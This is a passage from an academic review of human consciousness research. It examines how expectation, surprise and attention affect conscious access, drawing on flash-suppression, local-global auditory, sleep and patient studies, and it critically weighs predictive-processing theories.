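While the breakthrough experiments measure when a stimulus reaches awareness, other experiments test whether it does so at all. In *Expectation-based blindness*, Zivony and Eimer (2023) showed 613 people rapid streams of objects in the middle of the screen. People had to identify the one object in each stream that was marked by a particular shape. For 19 trials, the marked object belonged to the same category. On the twentieth, it came from another category without warning, and people were less likely to report it correctly.

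This result is striking because people knew where the object would appear and that it mattered, and they had no second task to distract them. Earlier experiments in which people overlooked things had usually directed their attention elsewhere. Each person can be surprised only once, so the experiment needed 613 participants. The stream also moves on quickly, so some people may have glimpsed the unexpected object and lost it before they could work out what it was. That would still be a failure of access, though perhaps not of experience.

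*Dynamic Interactions between Top-Down Expectations and Conscious Awareness* reports a similar benefit in the attentional blink, a lapse of a few tenths of a second in which people who have just spotted one target in a stream tend to miss the next. In three experiments, people were more likely to notice the second target when they had correctly expected it.

Expectation also affects which of two rival images people see first. In 2011 Rachel Denison and colleagues showed viewers a grating that turned in regular steps, then gave the two eyes gratings at right angles to each other. The first grating viewers saw was more often the one that continued the rotation. Both gratings were strong, so a lower standard for reporting a faint signal could not explain the result, but a preference for naming the expected grating when the first impression was mixed or unclear still could.

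### Predictions that come from one's own actions

People also predict what they will see from what they are doing. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues had participants turn virtual objects by hand while flash suppression hid the objects. The objects reached awareness sooner when they followed the participant's movements live than when they replayed earlier movements. It made no difference whether an object turned the same way as the hand or the opposite way. If the benefit came from predicting the object's specific motion, direction should have mattered, so the benefit may come from being in control.

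Skora, Seth and Scott (2021), in *Sensorimotor predictions shape reported conscious visual experience*, tested newly learned predictions. Participants learned to press with the index finger for one abstract shape and with the little finger for another. The shapes then appeared under flash suppression, and participants pressed with one of those fingers to report when each shape became visible. In the first experiment, with 49 people, shapes that matched the finger became visible only 45 milliseconds sooner than shapes that didn't, and the evidence favoured no effect. The researchers suspected that using the same finger throughout a block had made the movement automatic. When they changed the finger from trial to trial with 55 new people, matching shapes became visible 293 milliseconds sooner, after about six and a half seconds.

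The evidence for the second result may be weaker than the statistical model suggests. Each participant gave at most eight breakthrough times, and the times varied a great deal. A simpler test comparing the two fingers found a difference of 393 milliseconds, which was far from significant (*p* = 0.715). The model treats a difference of 293 milliseconds as decisive, so the two methods make very different assumptions about the noise. Skora and colleagues also accept that a shape, once visible, might prompt the matching finger to move faster.

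In both experiments, a fourth shape that participants had never seen before reached awareness faster than either the matching or the mismatching shapes. This also ran against the theory, because the new shape was the least expected.

### The case for surprise

In another 2011 experiment, Liad Mudrik and colleagues also found evidence that surprise helps. They used flash suppression to hide photographs, some of which showed a person doing something ordinary, such as putting a plate of cookies into an oven. In others the object was wrong, such as a chessboard instead of the cookies. The odd scenes became visible sooner. A year later, Asael Sklar and colleagues reported that sentences such as "I ironed coffee" also became visible sooner than sensible ones.

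If these results held up, the brain would have to recognise the oven, the chessboard and the mismatch between them before the person saw anything. But a picture of a chessboard also differs physically from a picture of a plate of cookies. Although Mudrik's group matched the pictures for brightness and contrast, among other things, Pinto and colleagues point out that small physical differences can change how well a mask works. In 2016, Pieter Moors and colleagues repeated the scene experiment and tried to rule out such differences. Across three experiments, they found no convincing evidence that odd scenes became visible sooner.

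*Breaking continuous flash suppression* (Gayet, Van der Stigchel and Paffen, 2014) distinguishes studies that compare different kinds of picture, such as upright and inverted faces, from studies that compare pictures that match or fail to match something the viewer already has in mind. In Pinto's experiments, a face was expected on one trial and unexpected on another, so the pictures themselves could not explain the difference. In Mudrik's experiment, the chessboard was always the out-of-place object, so differences between the pictures could have contributed to the result. "Unexpected" also has a different meaning in the two sets of experiments. After the cue "house", a face violates a prediction that the viewer holds at that moment. Mudrik's viewers were not expecting cookies when they saw the chessboard, so it violated no prediction of that kind.

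Pictures that matter to survival might give better evidence that surprising things reach awareness first. In *Surprising Threats Accelerate Conscious Perception*, McFadyen, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2022) hid neutral and fearful faces using flash suppression. In each block, 83 percent of the faces had one expression and 17 percent the other, and a word at the start told participants which would be more common. Participants judged only whether each face leaned clockwise or counterclockwise, which did not depend on its expression. In two experiments, with 31 and 32 people, they responded faster to neutral faces when these were expected, but faster to fearful faces when these were unexpected. The pattern came mainly from people with high trait anxiety. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that the brain prioritizes unexpected threats.

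The design allows a duller explanation. Neutral faces were expected in the mostly neutral blocks, and so fearful faces were unexpected in those same blocks. Both of the faster conditions therefore came from mostly neutral blocks, and both of the slower ones from mostly fearful blocks. If people simply responded more slowly during a long run of frightened faces, the results would look exactly like this:

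| | Mostly neutral block | Mostly fearful block |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral face | Expected, faster | Unexpected, slower |
| Fearful face | Unexpected, faster | Expected, slower |

Anxious people might be expected to slow down among frightened faces. McFadyen and colleagues also recorded EEG and found the same interaction in the earliest stages of the brain's response, so a late change of strategy is less likely to be the whole explanation. But a difference in mood or alertness between blocks could also affect early responses. Cueing the expression on every trial, as Pinto did with faces and houses, would rule this out, because expected and unexpected threats would then come from the same block.

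### Expected first, then surprising

In 2020, Clare Press, Peter Kok and Daniel Yon offered a way to reconcile two conflicting sets of findings. Research on perception tends to find that expectation sharpens what people see. Research on movement tends to find that the brain tones down the predictable results of a person's own actions, which is the usual explanation for why people cannot tickle themselves. Both tendencies make sense for an animal, because favouring the expected gives it a more accurate picture when its senses are unreliable, and favouring the unexpected directs it to what it can learn from.

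Press and her co-authors propose that perception first leans towards what the person expects, and that a later process boosts the input if it turns out to be strongly surprising. By surprise they mean how far reliable input makes the brain revise its beliefs, which is the bottom row of the table about locating a sound. All three sounds there were equally far from the expected position, but the clear one produced a revision of 32.4 and would be a good candidate for the boost, whereas the faint one produced a revision of only 2.0 and could pass as noise. Similarly, any particular pattern of dots in television static is extremely improbable, but it should not get a boost because it doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

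The refrigerator example fits this proposal well. When the hum stops, the silence is unexpected and unmistakable, so the listener's brain has to revise its beliefs considerably. Skora and colleagues also consider the proposal for their unfamiliar shape, but repetition might explain that result more simply. Participants had seen each trained shape about 40 times in the previous few minutes, and the visual system responds less to recently repeated stimuli.

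People seem to tolerate small departures from what they predict. In *Visual anticipation biases conscious decision making but not bottom-up visual processing*, Mathews, Cetnarski and Verschure (2015) asked 13 people to watch ten circles moving in straight lines and press a button whenever one jumped. They mapped a region around the expected path where people tended to miss jumps, and they propose that a departure requires attention only outside this region. On some trials, people also had to recite the alphabet backwards, skipping every other letter, and this mental effort affected their anticipation. But a short jump is a weak signal as well as a small surprise, so the region might exist even in a brain that predicted nothing.

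Almost any result could fit the two-stage proposal. Experimenters can credit an advantage for expected pictures to the early stage and an advantage for unexpected pictures to the later one. To be informative, the proposal must specify in advance how much surprise triggers the boost. One test would show the same pictures at several probabilities, from very likely to nearly impossible, and make them strong enough to leave little doubt about what they are. If there are two stages, breakthrough should be fastest for the likely pictures, slowest for the moderately unlikely ones and faster again for the nearly impossible ones. The best-guess view alone would predict that breakthrough slows steadily as the pictures become less likely.

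Pinto's results fill in part of that curve. Pictures with a probability of 10 percent reached awareness later than pictures with a probability of 74 percent. If the two-stage proposal is right, the less probable pictures must have been too faint when they broke through, or not surprising enough, to get the boost. That is plausible because suppressed pictures are among the least reliable visual input. It also suggests that flash suppression is a poor method for studying the second stage, and that researchers who rely on it will mostly find evidence for the first.

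### What the results mean for the two views

The experiments favour the best-guess view over the claim that access goes to whatever produces the most error, but they favour other views just as much. Fleming's model predicts Pinto's results, as the calculation showed, and so should the theory of Whyte's group, because prior knowledge helps a belief become decisive enough to guide a choice. The results are even compatible with the view that prediction ends before consciousness begins. Melloni and her colleagues found that brain activity separated seen from unseen characters at about 200 milliseconds when people knew what to expect, and at about 300 when they did not. Victor Lamme, replying in *The latency of visual consciousness is variable*, treats consciousness as the outcome of an unconscious inference. On that reading, good priors make the outcome arrive earlier but don't explain why it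 is conscious.

Solms's position is harder to assess, because a participant in these experiments has two sources of uncertainty. One is the mismatch between the cue and the picture. This is larger for an unexpected picture, so on a simple reading of his theory an unexpected picture should reach awareness sooner, which the results contradict. The other is her uncertainty about whether anything has appeared yet. An expected picture resolves this sooner, and Solms could say that she was conscious of this uncertainty all along. He could add that photographs of houses aren't relevant to any bodily need. Both replies protect the theory by placing these experiments outside its scope. If he makes them, he should accept the fearful faces as a fair test, and a version that cues each trial separately could then count for or against his theory.

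In nearly all of this research, people were looking for the thing whose probability the experimenters varied, but the listener at her desk was not listening for the refrigerator's hum. A best-guess theorist who relies on Pinto's experiments has to explain why expecting a face helps someone see it while expecting a hum doesn't help her hear it. An experiment could compare the two cases by giving people equally reliable predictions about two faint sounds and asking them to listen for only one. If expectation speeds up awareness of only that sound, a high prior helps only when the stimulus is relevant to what the person is doing.

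## Does the brain register prediction errors without awareness?

The mismatch negativity occurs even in people absorbed in a book. If it is a prediction error and they do not notice the odd tone that causes it, prediction error alone cannot be enough for conscious access. Theorists who tie access to error usually reply that only some errors count, especially errors about longer and more abstract patterns. To test this reply, experimenters need a sound that is surprising only because it breaks such a pattern.

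### The local-global test

Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues designed such a test in 2009. Faugeras, Rohaut and colleagues used it with hospital patients and healthy volunteers in *Event related potentials elicited by violations of auditory regularities* (2012). The listener hears five short tones in about two thirds of a second. The first four are the same, and the fifth is either the same (AAAAA) or different (AAAAB). After a pause of about a second and a half, another group of five follows. Each block starts with 20 to 30 repetitions of one group, so the listener learns what is normal. After that, 80 percent of the groups are of that kind and 20 percent are of the other, and the listener counts the rare ones.

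In half of the blocks, AAAAB is the usual group of tones, so five identical tones are unexpected even though no tone differs from the one before it.

| Group | Block where AAAAA is normal | Block where AAAAB is normal |
|---|---|---|
| AAAAA | No break | Breaks the pattern across groups |
| AAAAB | Breaks both patterns | Breaks the pattern within the group |

The experimenters average over both kinds of block. They find the local response by comparing all the groups that end in a different tone with all those that end in the same tone, so rare and common groups balance out. They find the global response by comparing all the rare groups with all the common ones, so the effect of a different final tone balances out.

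In predictive terms, two levels of the hierarchy make conflicting predictions about the fifth tone in a block of mostly AAAAB. A level that tracks the last few tones predicts another A, while a level that tracks the whole block predicts a B, so one of them makes an error whichever tone comes.

In healthy volunteers, the local response began about 124 milliseconds after the start of the fifth tone, with the usual mismatch negativity. The global response ran from 284 to 660 milliseconds and included a P3b. All eight volunteers showed a global response, and seven showed a local one.

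Marti, Thibault and Dehaene (2014), in *How Does the Extraction of Local and Global Auditory Regularities Vary*, found that responses at 100 to 130 milliseconds depended essentially on which tones tend to follow each other over a short span. This is a little awkward for predictive coding, because when AAAAB is the usual sequence, the higher level's prediction of a B should travel down and cancel at least some of the lower level's error.

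### Distracted listeners

When Bekinschtein's group also gave listeners a demanding visual task while the tones played, the local response remained but the global response disappeared. Afterwards, these listeners could not report any pattern across the groups. Marti and colleagues likewise found that visual distraction did not change the early response. Perez, Valente and colleagues (2021) report in *Auditory Event-Related “Global Effect” Predicts Recovery of Overt Consciousness* that when listeners received no instructions, only those who noticed the pattern showed a global response.

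The global response is therefore closely associated with awareness of the pattern. It is less clear that the local response occurs without awareness, because a distracted listener might miss the pattern and still hear that one tone was different. To show that the brain registers an error without awareness, experimenters need evidence that the person did not notice the specific change that caused it.

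### Sleeping listeners

Sleep should provide evidence on this question, since sleepers generally do not notice quiet sounds. In *Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep* (2015), Strauss, Sitt and colleagues recorded EEG and MEG while people heard groups of five vowels before, during and after a morning nap. Participants pressed a button when they heard a rare group.

In the lightest stage of sleep, people sometimes still pressed the button, and when they did, the global response lasted from 176 to 700 milliseconds. It disappeared abruptly once they stopped pressing, and stayed absent in deeper sleep and in rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep.

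In people who were awake, the local response had an early part before 100 milliseconds, a sharp peak at about 150 milliseconds, and a late part after about 240 milliseconds. During sleep, the early and late parts remained, but the peak, which corresponds to the mismatch negativity, disappeared. A computer program trained to recognise the local response in waking people scored about 0.80 at this peak (guessing gives 0.5), but it did no better than guessing on data from sleepers.

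To work out what had survived, the researchers needed to separate prediction from adaptation, the weaker response of neurons to repeated input. A new tone excites neurons that have not adapted, so it can produce a larger response even without prediction. A larger response to the last tone of the group AAAAB fits either explanation, because that tone is both new and unexpected.

In a second experiment, Strauss and colleagues usually played the alternating tones ABABA but sometimes played ABABB. If the brain predicts tones, it should respond more to the final B, which unexpectedly repeats the previous tone. Adaptation implies a smaller response to a repeated tone, or no difference. Waking listeners responded more to the unexpected repetition, with a single peak at about 150 milliseconds. Sleepers showed no significant difference.

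"Disruption of hierarchical predictive coding during sleep" concludes that adaptation to sounds continues during sleep while prediction of them breaks down. If so, the local response in sleep is poor evidence for unconscious prediction error, because the parts of it that survive are probably not prediction errors. But a program trained on the sleepers' own data could still tell odd final vowels from repeated ones at 108 to 172 milliseconds. The sleeping brain therefore responds differently to the two at that time, though what this response reflects is uncertain.

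Another result suggests that sleepers can register breaks in a pattern they already know. When people had heard the groups of vowels before falling asleep, rare groups produced a brief response over the front of the head, at 48 to 188 milliseconds. Groups introduced during sleep produced no such response. Strauss and colleagues suggest that a familiar group is stored as a single template, much like a word, and that even the response to rare familiar groups might come from adaptation.

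*The Role of Top-Down Modulation in Shaping Sensory Processing Across Brain States* gives a reason to consider adaptation as a rival explanation to prediction error. Neurons adapt to particular stimuli as early as the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex. True deviance detection seems to begin in the cortex, and a larger proportion of neurons show it at higher levels. This pattern fits predictive coding, which relies on feedback between levels. It also means that a low-level area's larger response to a changed stimulus is weak evidence of prediction error unless the experiment controls for repetition.

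### Simulating the sleeping brain

In the sleep simulation by Whyte and colleagues, the listener hears ten groups and gradually comes to expect one kind. The tenth group either fits this expectation or breaks it. The model's upper level infers which kind of group is playing, and making its beliefs about how the pattern unfolds less precise reproduces the loss of the global response.

An example with invented numbers shows why the lower precision matters. Suppose that at the first tone the upper level is 95 percent sure that the group is the kind that ends in a B. A waking brain might assume a 99 percent chance that the kind of group stays the same from one tone to the next. Without evidence from the tones, it would still be 92 percent sure by the fifth tone. If the chance falls to 70 percent, it would be only 51 percent sure. The upper level then has almost no expectation for a final A to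 violate, so it hardly changes its beliefs and the P3b-like response nearly vanishes. The lower level in this model does not depend on step-by-step transitions, so its early response stays the same.

The simulation matches the global response but not the local one. Whyte and colleagues cite the sleep experiment as evidence that the early response survives, and their model preserves a response like the mismatch negativity. But the mismatch negativity is the part of the early response that Strauss and colleagues could no longer detect in sleep. A better model would also lose the lower-level prediction error and keep only adaptation.

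Active inference could probably accommodate this. Strauss and colleagues suggest that sleep may reduce the precision of sensory signals, which would weaken prediction errors from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. Sleepers would then miss the sounds because the upper level had little to respond to. In the simulation, by contrast, the lower level registers the odd tone normally, but the upper level is too vague to respond.

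### Anaesthesia and brain injury

According to *Balancing Prediction and Surprise*, research on general anaesthesia and coma has found that the local response typically survives while later responses do not appear. *Sedation Modulates Frontotemporal Predictive Coding Circuits and the Double Surprise Acceleration Effect* examines what happens between the local and later responses, using EEG recorded during the local-global test. It divides the brain's response into three phases. Auditory regions respond first, then interact with the inferior frontal cortex, and finally activity spreads across frontal and parietal regions. Sedation with propofol weakened the interactions in the middle phase. The researchers propose that propofol disrupts the brain's estimates of how precise its errors are, so fewer errors reach the global workspace. This interpretation is reasonable, but an interaction between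 two regions is not a direct measurement of precision.

Faugeras and colleagues tested patients with brain injuries and other neurological disorders at the bedside and analysed 65 usable recordings from 49 people. Patients in a vegetative state are sometimes awake with their eyes open but show no purposeful behaviour. Minimally conscious patients show limited signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes.

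| Group | Recordings | Local response | Global response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 8 | 88% | 100% |
| Conscious patients | 13 | 62% | 54% |
| Minimally conscious patients | 28 | 32% | 14% |
| Vegetative patients | 24 | 25% | 8% |

The two vegetative patients with a global response showed clear signs of consciousness three and four days later, so the researchers think these patients had probably been conscious during the test. If so, no unconscious patient showed a global response.

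The local response became less common as consciousness became more impaired, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that it is automatic. Deafness is unlikely to explain the decline, because the brain's response to the first quarter of a second of sound did not differ between the groups. As in sleep, the remaining responses to the sequence AAAAB could reflect either prediction or adaptation.

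Perez and colleagues later studied 309 patients and found a global response in 23 percent of vegetative patients, 23 percent of minimally conscious patients, and 52 percent of those who had emerged into full consciousness. They used looser criteria than in 2012, accepting a significance level of 0.05 instead of 0.01 and counting a patient as positive if any one of her recordings was. So either many patients who seem vegetative have hidden awareness, or the test produces false positives.

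The patients' later outcomes help only a little to decide between these explanations. Among survivors, 80 percent of those with a global response had recovered consciousness after six months, compared with 58 percent of those without. But when the researchers excluded patients who were already conscious when tested, the global response no longer predicted recovery (*p* = 0.26). A missing global response is even less informative, because nearly half of the conscious patients in 2012 lacked one. A patient has to understand the instructions, remember them and keep counting to produce the response.

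### Changes that people cannot see

Vision allows a more direct test, because experimenters can make a change invisible to people who are awake. In *Detecting (Un)seen Change*, Rowe, Tsuchiya and Garrido (2020) surrounded a stream of letters with 750 moving dots. Participants pressed a key whenever a letter repeated and ignored the dots. At times, half of the dots moved in the same direction, which was easy to see. At other times, only 5 percent did, and the motion looked random. The shared direction changed every few seconds.

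In EEG recordings from 19 people, invisible changes produced a brief response at about 150 to 160 milliseconds, towards the back of the head on the left. Visible changes produced a later and more widespread response, from about 275 to 400 milliseconds. The researchers call both responses prediction errors. If they are right, the brain can register a prediction error even when the person cannot see the change that caused it.

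The evidence that the changes were invisible is decent but not conclusive. After the EEG session, participants had to pick the direction of motion from four options, and the researchers excluded anyone who did reliably better than chance with the 5 percent displays. In some ways the motion was easier to detect in this test than in the EEG session, because people attended to the dots and saw them for longer. But each person had only 30 trials at each level, and the researchers' rule would still have counted someone as unaware if they got 12 right, when guessing would give 7 or 8. Some of the participants who were kept may also just have been unlucky, a problem with selecting people by their scores that Jimenez and colleagues describe. More reassuringly, eight people who tried to detect the changes directly showed no sensitivity to them in the 5 percent displays.

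The visible and invisible displays also differed physically, as Rowe and colleagues point out. Stronger motion could cause a later and wider response whether or not people are aware of it. "Visible" means that people could see the direction when they tried. The researchers did not ask whether participants noticed the changes while they were busy with the letters.

Their model of the connections between brain areas raises doubts about the label "prediction error". In the model, both kinds of change involved a release from adaptation in visual areas, as neurons that had adapted to one direction gave way to less adapted ones. Visible changes also involved weaker feedback from a motion area to the primary visual cortex. Predictive coding would normally imply stronger feedback, as the higher area sends down a revised prediction. Rowe and colleagues suggest that the brain might suspend its predictions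 once they fail. This is possible, but the theory could then accommodate either stronger or weaker feedback.

A cleaner experiment would combine this kind of display with the ABABB pattern. Directions would alternate, and occasionally one would repeat instead of changing. If an invisible repetition still produced an extra response, adaptation could not easily explain it.

Eye movements can also reveal prediction errors that people don't report. In *Differential neural mechanisms for early and late prediction error detection*, Malekshahi, Seth and colleagues (2016) asked people to press a button whenever a moving object jumped off its path. People pressed for about 35 percent of the jumps. About 12 percent of jumps drew an extremely fast, reflex-like eye movement, but only 5.5 percent drew both this movement and a later button press. Some of the fast movements could have been coincidences,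 although they went more often to places where an object had jumped than to other places.

These fast movements were about equally likely whether the object strayed a little or a lot from its expected path, but the button presses depended on how far it strayed. Malekshahi and colleagues conclude that conscious detection depends on the size of a mismatch, not just its presence. However, larger departures are also easier to see, and someone who saw a small jump might not have felt sure enough to press.

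### Are errors at higher levels enough?

The evidence for prediction errors without awareness is fairly good for unseen changes, but weaker in sleep than it first appears. A defender of the error view can accept this evidence and hold that conscious access requires an error at a level that deals with longer stretches of time. The global response fits this view well because it is a response to a surprise in the pattern, disappears when people are asleep or distracted, and is associated with noticing the pattern.

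But access does not always require a higher-level error. Someone who ignores the pattern can still hear an odd tone, and Faugeras and colleagues suggest that some patients without a global response may have been conscious of the local change. Similarly, a person can notice that the refrigerator's hum has stopped without having learned any pattern of stops and starts. A defender could reasonably reply that "the refrigerator is running" is itself a slow, high-level belief, but would then have to say in advance which beliefs count as high-level.

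The brief response to familiar groups during sleep may be a counterexample in the opposite direction, since the brain seems to register a rare pattern without awareness. If the brain had stored each group as a single template, however, the response may belong to a lower level. The defence would then hold, but only because practice can move a pattern from one level to another.

A higher-level error also need not be a lower-level error that has moved up the hierarchy. People with left spatial neglect, usually after damage to the right side of the brain, tend to overlook things on their left. *Deficits of hierarchical predictive coding in left spatial neglect* reports that when odd tones on the right were common, rare odd tones on the left produced no mismatch negativity but an enhanced P3b. With the sides reversed, rare odd tones on the right produced a mismatch negativity but no P3b. Each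 response can therefore occur without the other, which does not fit a theory in which errors simply climb the hierarchy until the person notices them.

### Does the P3b mark access or report?

Both the sleep researchers and Faugeras and colleagues treat the P3b as a sign of conscious processing. But in most of these experiments, participants had to count the rare groups or press a button for them, so the P3b might instead reflect using the information for a task. Strauss and colleagues reply that the global response looked almost identical when waking people only had to attend to the sounds. That rules out preparing a movement as the explanation, but the response could still reflect attending to the sounds and keeping track of them, which sleepers cannot do.

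Experiments that make a visible stimulus irrelevant to the task separate the two explanations better. Michael Pitts and colleagues found no P3b when participants plainly saw the squares but did not need them for the task. Dellert and colleagues found a similar result with faces, using simultaneous EEG and fMRI. When people were aware of the faces but did not need them, visual areas responded strongly and the EEG showed a large N170, a negative wave about 170 milliseconds after a face appears, but prefrontal activity was weak and there was no P3b. When the faces mattered for the task, prefrontal activity was strong and there was a large P3b.

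These results make it very unlikely that the P3b is necessary for access. People who had no use for the faces presumably had access to them, not just experience of them. Block's definition of access requires only that information be available for reasoning and report, and people who know they are seeing faces could presumably say so if asked.

The size of the P3b is also a poor guide to how clearly someone sees. Whyte and Smith's model predicted that when people attend to an easily visible stimulus, the P3b should be smaller if they expected it. Whyte and colleagues report that Schlossmacher and colleagues confirmed this in 2020. If equally visible stimuli produce waves of different sizes, the P3b probably reflects how much the brain has to revise its expectations. That would also explain the global response, because only a rare group forces a revision.

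The frontal cortex may still play a part in access when the P3b is missing. Whyte and colleagues cite recordings from monkeys in which prefrontal activity reflected what the animal was perceiving even when it made no report, and others in which prefrontal activity changed before perception switched. They also predicted that signals from visual to prefrontal cortex should carry precise information about conscious contents without a report, and say a 2024 study by Rowe and colleagues confirmed this.

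This is good evidence that reporting does not create the frontal signals, but weaker evidence that the signals make content accessible, because researchers have also decoded unseen stimuli from frontal activity. To support the group's theory, an experiment would have to show that the signal is more decisive when people see the stimulus than when they miss it, without having them report anything in either case.

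### How early awareness could begin

If the P3b marks conscious access, people become aware of a stimulus at around 300 milliseconds or later. In healthy volunteers tested by Faugeras and colleagues, the P3b to a rare group of tones became detectable 448 milliseconds after the fifth tone began. Everything earlier, including the mismatch negativity and the N170, would then be unconscious preparation.

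If the P3b instead reflects using a content for a task, access could begin much earlier. The N170 in the face experiment is consistent with awareness at around 170 milliseconds, and Melloni and colleagues found a similar time, 200 milliseconds, for expected characters. But researchers cannot take the earliest response to a stimulus as the start of awareness, because invisible changes in motion also produced a response at about 150 milliseconds. They need to find the earliest difference in the brain's response between seeing and missing the same stimulus, and even that might reflect a cause of awareness instead of awareness itself.

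Whyte's group has no reason to expect conscious access to happen at a single time, since a belief should become able to guide a choice sooner for a clear or expected stimulus than for a faint or unexpected one. The time could even differ between two things a listener perceives about the same sound. At 200 milliseconds she might hear that the fifth tone was an A, and only at 450 realise that the group of tones had broken the pattern. The P3b would then mark when she realised this and be little evidence of when she heard the tone.

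## Do attention and active sampling decide what we become aware of?

Several of the theories discussed so far rely on attention to explain difficult cases, such as why the listener misses the refrigerator's hum while the woman in her kitchen sees the familiar cups. These explanations are incomplete without an account of what attention is, what directs it, and whether people can be aware of anything without it.

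### Attention as precision

Feldman and Friston (2010), in *Attention, Uncertainty, and Free-Energy*, treated attention as the brain's inference about how precise its signals are, and simulated neurons that work this way. In the example of locating a sound, a clear sound moved the brain's estimate further than a faint one. On their proposal, listening hard to the same sound has a similar effect, because the brain gives more weight to the errors from the ear.

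The proposal also explains why a bang draws attention, because strong signals tend to be less noisy than weak ones, and why people look where an arrow points, because arrows have led them to useful information before. Ransom and Fazelpour criticise the proposal but find it promising because an account of attention can be derived from the account of perception without adding mechanisms.

### Prediction with and without attention

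Expecting a face helped people see it in the flash suppression experiments, but expecting the refrigerator's hum doesn't help the listener hear it. In *Attention Reverses the Effect of Prediction in Silencing Sensory Signals*, Kok, Rahnev and colleagues (2012) found a possible reason by separating how likely a stimulus was from whether it mattered for the task.

At the start of each block of eight trials, a word indicated whether 75 percent of the stimuli would appear on the left or on the right. Before each stimulus, a small triangle showed people which side to attend to but did not predict where the stimulus would appear. A faint grating then flashed on one side for 50 milliseconds. People reported its tilt if it was on the attended side and ignored it otherwise.

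The researchers analysed fMRI data from 17 people. Predicted gratings produced a weaker response in the primary visual cortex than unpredicted ones on the unattended side (*p* = 0.029) and a stronger response on the attended side (*p* = 0.039). A best-guess theorist can use this pattern to explain the hum by saying that prediction weakens its signal when nobody is listening for it and strengthens the signal when somebody is.

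The theory of precision does not straightforwardly imply the reversal, however. If attention multiplied every error by the same amount, the unpredicted grating would still produce the larger response, as these invented numbers show:

| | Predicted grating | Unpredicted grating |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the error | 1 | 3 |
| Response without attention (precision 1 for both) | 1 | 3 |
| Response if attention doubles both precisions | 2 | 6 |
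| Response if attention raises precision to 5 where a grating is predicted and 1.5 elsewhere | 5 | 4.5 |

Only the bottom row shows the reversal. Kok and colleagues therefore assume that attention raises precision mainly where the viewer already predicts a stimulus, as in Feldman and Friston's simulations. The exact values in their illustration are arbitrary. A theory in which attention only amplifies whatever a person is looking for could also explain a larger response to attended gratings.

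The trials on which a predicted grating failed to appear are more informative. When people attended to the left and expected a grating there, but it appeared on the right, the part of visual cortex that handles the left side responded more than when they had expected nothing there (*p* of about 0.01 in all three areas tested). There was no stimulus on that side to amplify, so the extra response looks like a reaction to the violated prediction. On the unattended side, a missing grating made no detectable difference.

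The experiment measured responses in the visual cortex, not awareness. People judged the tilt correctly on 87 percent of the trials that required an answer, and nobody asked them what they saw on the other side. The results support the idea that attention changes how predictions affect a signal, but they are weaker evidence about whether that change determines what a person notices.

### What directs attention

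Ransom, Fazelpour and Mole (2017), in *Attention in the predictive mind*, doubt that precision can explain voluntary attention. Their main example is a 1975 experiment by Ulric Neisser and Robert Becklen, who showed people two superimposed films, one of a hand-clapping game and the other of a ball game. Viewers could easily follow either game while ignoring the other and switch between them at will, but they struggled to follow both at once.

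The films are a problem for any theory on which attention goes to the largest prediction error. Someone following the hand game predicts it fairly well, so the ball game produces most of the error, yet she ignores the ball game. Attention cannot simply go to the smallest error either, because then we would attend least to surprising things. Precision seems to be one way to solve this problem.

But Ransom and colleagues understand precision as the reliability of a signal in a particular setting. Vision, for example, is less reliable in fog. The two films are equally clear, and nothing on the screen indicates that one is about to become more reliable. A brain that only tracked precision would therefore have no reason to switch from the hand game to the ball game when the viewer decides to. Ransom and colleagues conclude that something else must direct her attention, and that Hohwy was wrong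 to claim that the brain only minimises prediction error, but they do not reject predictive processing as a whole.

Hohwy's account of action, on which people act to make their predictions come true, offers a reply. Someone who expects a clearer view can get one by turning on a flashlight. Similarly, the viewer would expect a precise signal from the ball game and fulfil that expectation by giving the signal more weight. Ransom and colleagues object that this complicates the problem without solving it.

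They are right that the comparison with the flashlight is imperfect, because a flashlight improves the signal, whereas paying attention doesn't change the film. The reply also doesn't explain why she expects precision from the ball game in particular. Later active inference models can better explain why she attends to it, since they select policies by expected free energy, which includes preferences. An instruction to follow the ball game can be modelled as a preference for seeing it, and someone with no instruction might switch because she has become unsure what is happening in the other film. This explains the example, but it means accepting part of the objection, since her attention now depends on what she wants to see or hopes to learn.

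Ransom et al. (2020) use emotion to support the objection. Suppose a dog once startled you from behind a fence. You now watch the fence whenever you pass, although the dog is seldom there, because you dislike being startled. If attention went to the signals you expected to be most informative, you would look elsewhere. For example, if the dog is there 5 percent of the time and a nearby mailbox flag is equally likely to be up or down, looking at the fence would remove about 0.20 nats of uncertainty, and looking at the flag would remove about 0.69.

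An active inference theorist can add a dislike of being startled to the model. Suppose that watching the fence prevents the fright completely, while looking at the flag leaves the 5 percent chance of it. The formula for expected free energy then favours watching the fence only if the person's preferences assign being startled a probability below about one in a million. The mathematics allows so strong a dislike. But if a modeller chooses its value to make the simulated person watch the fence, the model describes her behaviour without explaining it, unless the same value also predicts something else she does.

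For conscious access, the reason precision increases matters less than the effect of the increase. Someone might give more weight to the ball game because she wants to see it, and the extra precision could still be what makes her aware of it.

### Attention without awareness

*Attention and Conscious Perception in the Hypothesis Testing Brain* (Hohwy, 2012) uses the precision account to relate attention to awareness. Conscious perception results from reducing prediction error, and attention from adjusting expected precision. A hypothesis can be accurate without being precise, or precise without being accurate, so either attention or awareness can occur with little of the other. A person who stares at the spot where an experimenter flashes a masked picture expects precise signals from that spot, but may have no hypothesis that fits the picture. Someone who glances at a street may have a fairly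 accurate hypothesis about a shopfront to which she paid little attention.

On Rorot's stricter reading of the scheme, a hypothesis must score fairly high on both dimensions to be conscious. This reading implies that awareness requires attention, but that people can attend to something without being aware of it.

There is good evidence that people can attend to things they are not aware of. In 1999 and 2004, Robert Kentridge and colleagues reported that a blindsight patient responded faster to targets in his blind area when a cue had directed his attention to their location, though he was not aware of the targets. In 2006, Yi Jiang and colleagues used flash suppression to hide pictures of naked people. The hidden pictures still drew viewers' attention, as shown by how well they judged a patch that appeared in the same place right afterwards. In 2011, Masataka Watanabe and colleagues found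 that attention strongly affected activity in the primary visual cortex whether or not viewers could see the stimulus, but that visibility made hardly any difference.

Kentridge's patient is hard to explain with Hohwy's scheme. Attention improved how the patient's brain processed the target, and he could tell one target from another, so his brain's belief about the target seems to have been fairly accurate and more precise than before. Yet he remained unaware of the target. Hohwy could say that accuracy and precision were both still too low, but he would need a way to measure them that did not depend on asking the patient what he saw.

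### Awareness with little attention

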